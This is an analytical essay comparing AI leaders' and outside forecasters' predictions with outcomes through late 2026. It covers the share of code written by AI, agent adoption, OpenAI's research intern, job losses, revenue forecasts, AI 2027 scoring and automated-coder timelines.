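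AI writes a much smaller share of the code at other companies. Developers at more than 400 companies estimated that AI wrote 51.9% of their code in the second quarter of 2026, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, found a share of 22% in the last quarter of 2025.

| Period | AI's share of code at Anthropic | AI's share of code at companies DX surveyed |
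|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | |
| October 2025 | About 50% (Redwood's estimate) | |
| October to December 2025 | | 22% |
| January to March 2026 | | 27.4% |
| April to June 2026 | Over 80% (May) | 51.9% |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | |

Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, eight to twelve months after Amodei's deadline. Redwood had guessed that this would happen 9 to 15 months after the original prediction. It took 14 to 18, so even Redwood was probably a little too optimistic. The exact date is uncertain because the two official figures may measure different things. The May figure covers merged code, while Infobae noted that the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes.

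For software in general, the prediction still hasn't come true more than a year after the deadline. DX's figures are also rough, since developers may be estimating how often they hand work to AI rather than how much code it writes, but even a large error wouldn't explain the gap between 22% and 90%. Amodei also said that AI might write "essentially all" code by March 2026, which didn't happen at Anthropic or elsewhere.

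Casual remarks from Anthropic were unreliable more than once. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, the official figure was just over 80%. Cherny hadn't written any code for more than two months, and he may have assumed his colleagues worked the same way.

In 2025, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a slower forecast that AI would write 95% of all code within five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. If the share had risen steadily from 22% at the end of 2025 to 95% in 2030, it would have been about 30% in mid-2026. DX's estimate was 51.9%, so Scott's forecast may prove too cautious.

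### Does more code mean more finished work?

AI can write 90% of a company's code without doing 90% of its engineers' work. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024, and Anthropic called even this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter may partly reflect a switch from measuring the typical engineer to measuring the average, which a few very heavy users can raise far above the typical level.

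Employees' own estimates are much lower. Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, gave several reasons why code might grow faster than useful research:

- AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing.
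- People may use AI to write code that they would never have bothered with before and that is worth only 5-20% as much as normal code.
- Researchers may write code with AI because it is fun.

In one version of METR's model, AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and the gain is 2.3 to 2.7 times before allowing for these problems.

Work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the gain. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI reduces that time to zero. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the engineer gets about 1.7 times as much done (1 / 0.6). To get ten times as much done, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the engineer's working time, including time spent on meetings, design decisions and reviews.

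Results at other companies fit this. DX reports that engineers at the median company it tracked completed 37% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) per week than a year earlier. The median pull request also grew from 44 to 72 lines. Together, these figures suggest that engineers produced roughly 2.2 times as many lines but completed only 1.4 times as many changes. Small companies and technology companies gained the most.

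Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not do any measured area of the work entirely by itself. In the month after that estimate, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code, so Anthropic's work appears much more automated when measured by code written than by research and development led.

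In January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering, a prediction that is about to come due. A month later, he gave Patel an estimate of one to two years for AI to do programming from start to finish. Anthropic's data offer some support for the shorter forecast, since Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of its most open-ended programming sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But engineers chose which tasks to give Claude, so this success rate doesn't mean that it can do most of their work, and the 26% figure suggests that it couldn't in August.

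### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". An agent is an AI program that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said ChatGPT would soon do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

A year later, the computer scientist and writer Newport concluded in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He wrote that programming agents such as Claude Code were impressive, but that other jobs had no equivalent. He described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to pick an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

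Newport was right about most office work, but "none" overstates it. Altman wrote only about the "first" agents, and programming agents were doing real work at some companies by the end of 2025. The harder part of his prediction was that agents would materially change companies' output. Even at OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

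OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its human researchers in June 2026, and by mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for each human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. At Anthropic, the value of the staff's use of Claude, also at customer prices, first exceeded the company's monthly payroll, excluding stock, in April. For these two companies, Altman's prediction came true about half a year late. However, an agent-workday measures only running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that 3.1 agent-workdays do not mean that the agents could replace three researchers.

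Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI but no longer works there, made nearly the opposite prediction. In October 2025 he said that agents would take about a decade to work properly because they weren't intelligent enough, according to *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025). He meant agents that could replace an employee, so what has happened in 2026 doesn't prove him wrong. But programming agents do seem to work, since OpenAI's researchers each use hundreds of dollars' worth a day.

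### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

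By that definition, OpenAI met its goal on time. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Tasks of several days, which the definition includes, presumably needed more help. But human interns need help too, and the goal was a system that works under direction. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

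OpenAI had some advantages over someone predicting an industry's future, because it chose the goal, decided how much money and compute to spend on it, and measured the result itself. It hasn't said publicly how well a system must perform to count as an intern, so another company with the same system might have announced success earlier or later.

In a related forecast in mid-2026, Anthropic said that by the end of the year AI could manage tasks that take a skilled person days, if its progress continued. This was a safer prediction than most because Claude could already handle 12-hour tasks in early 2026, and that length was doubling about every four months. Two more doublings would bring it to 48 hours, or six working days, by about November. OpenAI's intern was doing tasks of a few days by September.

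The researcher due in March 2028 is much harder to build. Kahn (2026) explained in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that it would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI reports "strong progress", but high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents do, and people decide which results to pursue.

Anthropic has tested one part of this ability. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, then asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whose choice was better. It preferred the choice of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The results show that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's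 researchers, because the test only used moments when they had chosen badly. The researcher's deadline is still fifteen months away.

A research project in April came closer to what OpenAI wants. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, getting a strong model to perform well with only a weaker model's supervision. In about a week, two people had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

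### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and an interviewer raised the warning with him that July (The Singju Post, 2025). Nothing close to half of those jobs had disappeared by May 2026, the early end of his range, but the range extends to May 2030.

The prediction will be hard to score even then. Companies could lay off junior staff or stop hiring them, and new kinds of entry-level jobs could replace the old ones. The fairest test is probably whether there are about half as many entry-level jobs as there would have been without AI, but nobody can directly observe how many there would have been. Amodei also said that AI "could" eliminate half of these jobs, so a smaller loss wouldn't strictly contradict him.

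His March 2025 interview helps explain why jobs might change late and then quickly. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as small parts of the work still needed a person. He expected AI to eventually take over those parts too, first in programming and then in every industry. If he is right, employment could stay steady for years while AI does a growing share of each job, so the absence of mass layoffs in 2026 is only weak evidence against the warning.

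In October 2025, Amodei said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", or even more. But if each engineer can produce ten times as much, a company keeps the same number only if it wants ten times as much software. Anthropic apparently did, since it grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Few companies have sales growing that fast, and The Information expected OpenAI to offer few internships to humans, the kind of job Amodei was worried about.

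Both leaders have since softened their language. In 2026 Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a "jobs apocalypse", and Amodei began saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs rather than whole jobs, according to Newport. Amodei's newer prediction could come true without anyone losing a job, so its success would not confirm his original warning.

In February 2026, Suleyman predicted that AI would reach "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within twelve to eighteen months. A headline presented this as a prediction that all white-collar work would be automated, which is a stronger claim. Suleyman would be right if AI could match people on most individual tasks by August 2027, even if companies still employed nearly everyone they do now.

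### Early inside the companies, late elsewhere

The leaders were usually right about the direction of change but too early about the date, especially for people outside their companies. AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025 and about half of the code at the companies in DX's data in the second quarter of 2026, a lag of six to eight months, although the two figures were measured differently. If the lag stays the same, AI will write 90% of the code at those companies in the first half of 2027, almost two years after Amodei expected. Large companies outside the technology industry may take longer, because DX found that they were falling further behind.

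This may be why Amodei's date was so early. He could see teams at Anthropic quickly handing their programming to AI, but those teams had early access to the models, knew how to use them and had strong reasons to try. Even the rest of Anthropic took about a year longer than he predicted.

Predictions about what AI can do also did better than those about its effects on companies. OpenAI's prediction of an AI intern and Anthropic's forecast of days-long tasks required only a capable system. Altman's prediction about agents required companies to reorganise their work around such a system, and Amodei's warning about jobs requires them to replace workers as well.

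Of the three predictions that missed their deadlines, only Amodei's about 90% of the code was firmly worded ("I think we'll be there"). He and Altman used "may" in the other two. A prediction that uses "may" can never be completely wrong, so a critic who counts only clear failures would treat Amodei's most useful prediction as the worst of the three. Redwood worried about this too, and praised him for making a prediction that others could check.

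## How well have other forecasters done?

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't see unreleased models or monthly sales, but most of them aren't trying to sell shares in those companies. In one-year forecasts, they have predicted AI test scores fairly well and revenue badly. Longer-term forecasts have been wrong by being too early and too late. The founders of AI research expected machines to do all human work by the 1980s, while most experts of the past decade expected AI to master writing and mathematics years later than it did.

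### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In the winter of 2024-25, the AI Digest, a publication that explains trends in AI, asked people to forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared the 421 responses with what happened.

Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 421 respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. A few were well-known forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who came third. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The survey therefore shows how well people who expect fast progress can predict it, but is weak evidence about AI researchers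 in general.

Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering the survey, and this raised some of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
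| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is rough, though, because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is the highest possible average.

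The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Judging by respondents' written explanations, Epoch thought many hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected the companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 7 points too high because many people expected scores to rise quickly towards the test's practical limit of about 90%.

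People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A year of results therefore couldn't show whose timeline was better. Some people with long timelines also expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that the tests measure progress towards human-level AI.

Respondents did less well on real-world events. They put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Their average squared error was (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the miss on biological threats had a clear cause. Respondents didn't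 expect AI to give real help to people with only basic training.

They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The result was about 0.6%.

### Why was the revenue forecast so low?

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch called this the most striking result of the survey and tested two explanations that would make the forecasters look better.

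The survey gave its starting figures as run rates, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth factor would have arrived at a run rate, whatever they thought the question meant. Some respondents might still have misread the question and forecast revenue for the whole year. $16 billion would have been a good forecast of that, since OpenAI and Anthropic together recognised about $17.6 billion in 2025. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly wrote about annualised revenue, only two wrote about a full year, and the other 22 were too vague to classify.

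The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's run rate from August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would turn $6.4 billion into about $22 billion. Epoch used a factor of 3, the top of the range that many respondents mentioned, and got $19.2 billion. A current starting figure would therefore have closed at most about 40% of the gap.

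The rest of the error came from revenue growing by a factor of about 4.8. Even people who thought AI might replace all human labour within five years didn't expect AI companies' revenue to grow that fast. Neither did Anthropic, whose projection that February was less than half of its actual revenue.

On Metaculus (2024), a site that combines many people's forecasts, 13 forecasters answered the same question, and their combined estimate was $29.8 billion. That is almost exactly right, but they could revise their answers until December 31, 2025, when most of the news was already out, so their estimate can't be compared with a survey answer given a year earlier.

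The AI Digest's new survey for 2026 again includes revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. By this autumn, OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates alone totaled about $131 billion, 4.3 times the three companies' combined figure at the end of 2025. Anyone who again assumed two- to threefold growth would have forecast $61 billion to $91 billion.

The companies' internal plans were no better as a guide. According to Epoch AI, the growth they were budgeting for would have brought OpenAI and Anthropic to at most $80 billion. Simply assuming that 2025's growth would repeat would have given $146 billion for December, which so far looks much closer.

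### How the AI 2027 scenario keeps score

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario, in April 2025. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming, uses AI to speed up its own research, and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024.

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of the following five years that held up surprisingly well, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author also helped write AI 2027. Some of his dates were too late. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

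In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measure a pace score, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out and at $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two to three months. Reality therefore moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, and the group scored this measure at 0.44.

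OpenAI's revenue run rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the gain needed to reach the 85% the group had predicted.

The scenario is built on "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, but its score for uplift was only 0.17. In comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the forecasters explained that the score was low mostly because they now think AI was helping less at the starting point, April 2025, than they had believed. Since then, uplift has grown about as fast as they expected, from that lower level.

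Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That number depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging the categories gives 58-66%, while averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred to average the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate the result.

A pace score can be turned into a date. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by the pace score of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. This method assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and that only their speed is uncertain. If AI could keep improving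 at programming without taking over research, forecasters could not tell that in advance from the pace score.

Descriptive predictions scored better than numerical ones. The group considered most of its descriptive predictions on pace, including its forecast that AI agents for personal tasks would struggle to find users while coding agents changed the programming profession. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from 2025, reached a similar view. It estimated that events were about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, but acknowledged that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

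### From 65% to 75%

The group graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It estimated that events were moving at 70-90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% for its calculations. Part of the rise from its earlier estimate may come from a change of method, because the group dropped old predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores.

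They found the early 2026 chapter, about automating programming, very accurate. The middle of 2026 was "more of a miss". They doubted that China's government had merged the country's AI projects and concentrated computing power in them, as it does in the scenario, or that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the level of security the scenario gives OpenBrain. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which respondents to the AI Digest survey had also overestimated.

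Two forecasts for the end of 2026 can now be compared with results. In February, the group predicted that the leading company would have a run rate of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, although one member later gave a valuation of $3 trillion for December in the comments on Second Thoughts.

| Leading company | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $55 billion | $81 billion at the end of October |
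| Valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price, about $2.2 trillion on December 3 |
| Valuation divided by run rate | 45 | 27 (on December 3) |

NDTV Profit reported Anthropic's run rate as $81 billion, 47% above the scenario's figure of $55 billion. Anthropic passed $55 billion around July, five months earlier than in the scenario. Subtracting its cloud partners' share, to match OpenAI's accounting, would still leave about $75 billion.

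Anthropic's valuation will be close to the one in AI 2027, but probably below it. The company reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to bdnews24.com's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and its December 3 share price implies about $2.2 trillion, 12% below the scenario's $2.5 trillion. That gap could change, given how much the shares have swung since the listing. AI 2027 projected that investors would pay 45 times current sales, but they are paying 27 times. Its valuation was still roughly right because it also underestimated sales, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

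### Forecasting when AI will automate programming

The AI Futures Project also maintains forecasts of when certain AI systems will arrive. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In the August update, Lifland and colleagues described a simple way to estimate the date. They define coding uplift, u, as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so that u = 1 means no help at all. They assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The wait is then

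5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25, or about 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. Staff at Anthropic estimated an average of 4 in April, and starting there brings the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, figures METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 moves the date back to 2030.

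The group's full model also uses revenue as one of three ways to estimate the date. The companies' revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The group extended that trend to the revenue it would expect of a company with an automated coder. It warns that revenue also depends on factors such as margins and how much computing power a company uses for customers.

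Kokotajlo took some confidence from the fact that all three methods gave similar dates, although the authors had chosen the inputs for each method themselves and said they could have been subconsciously biased. The authors still ended up far apart:

| August 2026 forecast for the automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
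| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their forecasts have also moved a lot, first later and then earlier. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous one, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027.

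### The November surprise

The largest revision came in November, after METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

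*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given it less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder because it requires AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff. Lifland's previous median for it was around 2030.

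Other specialists were surprised too. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) said AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the material proprietary and useful to competitors. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from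 1.3 to 3 times. If the total were 1.3 times, AI would account for a speed-up of 1.24 times, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagreed more fundamentally. He argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail, so he and METR mostly looked at different companies.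 His objection still applies to METR's finding, because the 1.9 figure comes from benchmark scores.

### Predictions before 2020

Overconfident forecasts of human-level AI are as old as the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said it had misquoted him.

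These quotations became famous because they were wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covers a broader set of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If forecasters in every decade say "about twenty years", the field's forecast is receding, even though different people make it.

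Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced the reported similarity between experts and non-experts to a data-handling error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering of predictions around twenty years is still suspicious, for much the same reason that Axios distrusted the leaders' "few years".

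### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The table shows the date by which the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The AI Digest later used the same definition of that term.

| Survey | Responses | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
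| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The date researchers predicted hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. AI did not make 13 years' worth of progress between the two surveys, so many researchers must have been unsure of the earlier date or not kept up with the evidence for it.

The wording of the question matters even more. In 2023 the researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than their date for every task, even though an AI that can do every task should be able to do every job. Reporting only one of these dates gives a misleading idea of what researchers believe.

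The AI Digest's respondents expected the same machines 17 years earlier than the researchers did. More recent surveys suggest that expert opinion is moving towards the respondents' view. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) raised its expectations of how much AI will have changed the world by 2040.

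### Who was too early, and who was too late?

Milestones that AI has since reached allow a fairer test than human-level AI does, because everyone can see when they happened.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Expected | Reached | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats the world chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| AI writes a good high-school essay | AI researchers, 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 | 3 years too late |
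| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | AI experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too late |
| The same | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too late |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It included four AI milestones, three of them benchmark scores, and AI progressed much faster than most participants expected. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% probability, and the AI experts 24.6%. Superforecasters usually do well by starting from base rates and resisting exciting stories, but this approach fails when a trend suddenly accelerates.

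The 2016 researchers were too cautious about some tasks but too optimistic about folding laundry. They expected a robot to do it as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could. Recent experts mostly expected advances in language and mathematics later than they came. Models learn those skills from huge amounts of text, so the experts' errors are weak evidence about how soon AI will do physical work.

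Short-term forecasts can be as wrong as long-term ones. In a 2021 contest organised by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a test of competition problems, to rise from about 7% to 13% within a year, but it rose to 50%. The AI Digest's forecasters did far better on FrontierMath three years later, perhaps because by then they had seen how quickly scores could rise.

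A one-year forecast of a test score or a run rate has a known starting point, a recent trend and a result that arrives on schedule, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. People predicting AGI have had none of these. No AI had reached AGI, so there was no trend for AGI itself, and people disagree about what would count. Simon's prediction failed in 1985, but a researcher who predicted in 2016 that AGI would arrive in 2061 cannot be proven too optimistic for another 35 years. Good results on benchmarks don't establish whether an AGI forecast is right either, as the AI Digest's two groups showed.

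The automated coder is somewhere in between, because it has a definition and the forecasters gave probabilities. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it won't arrive by April 2030, and Lifland gave about 50%, so if it hasn't arrived by then, the result would favour Lifland's forecast by a factor of about five. But both forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave open which of them was right.

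## Do the companies act on their short timelines, and do they gain from stating them?

Kokotajlo and Lifland risk little more than their reputations when they predict a date. The leaders of AI companies, besides making predictions, order compute worth hundreds of billions of dollars, hire thousands of people and sell shares. Their spending is a clue to whether they believe their own timelines, and raising money may give them a reason to state short timelines even if they don't believe them.

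### Patel's objection and Amodei's reply

Patel interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in February 2026 and thought the company's caution about compute didn't fit Amodei's forecast. Amodei saw about even odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Employers pay roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do everything a Nobel laureate does should earn trillions. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. Even if such AI didn't arrive until 2029, the slow end of Amodei's range, Patel thought Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by then.

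Amodei replied that the revenue could arrive well after the technology. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after a country of geniuses existed. He could "stretch it to five years", though he was sceptical of that. AI might quickly invent a cure for a disease, but a company would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it. Anthropic has to order compute before it knows how long such steps will take, and an order sized for the fastest outcome could bankrupt it if revenue came later.

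Patel answered that an AI company needn't wait for customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to buy, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. He expects AI models to improve with the logarithm of the compute used to train them, so each doubling adds roughly the same gain but costs twice as much as the last. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion is fewer than two doublings. Patel objected that the difference would matter if a competitor bought the larger amount. Amodei agreed that the extra compute would bring some gain, but thought it too small to justify risking bankruptcy.

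Patel also suspected that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that AI can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and that AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company can copy a model that has already worked well.

Anthropic's experience supported Patel at the time. Amodei estimated that AI coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15-20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Slow adoption can't explain such a modest gain at the company that makes the models. The gain has since grown, judging by METR's November estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. Outside the industry, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff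 to corporate America outside of tech", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Amodei's theory of diffusion predicts a gap like this, but AI may also just be better at programming than at the work other industries need, as Patel suspected.

### Does the reply succeed?

Amodei's reply holds for compute that starts in 2027. Suppose a company can order enough compute to support either $300 billion or $1 trillion of yearly revenue. Its value is proportional to that revenue, but it goes bankrupt if it orders the larger amount and the revenue comes late. Even shareholders who don't mind risk should prefer the larger order only if the revenue has more than a 30% chance of arriving on time.

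Amodei gives even odds that the technology will arrive within three years, but the 2027 order would pay off only if the technology arrived in less than two years and customers adopted it almost at once. If each condition had a one-in-three chance, the chance of both would be about 11%. Someone could therefore sincerely expect a country of geniuses by 2029 and still refuse to order $1 trillion of compute for 2027.

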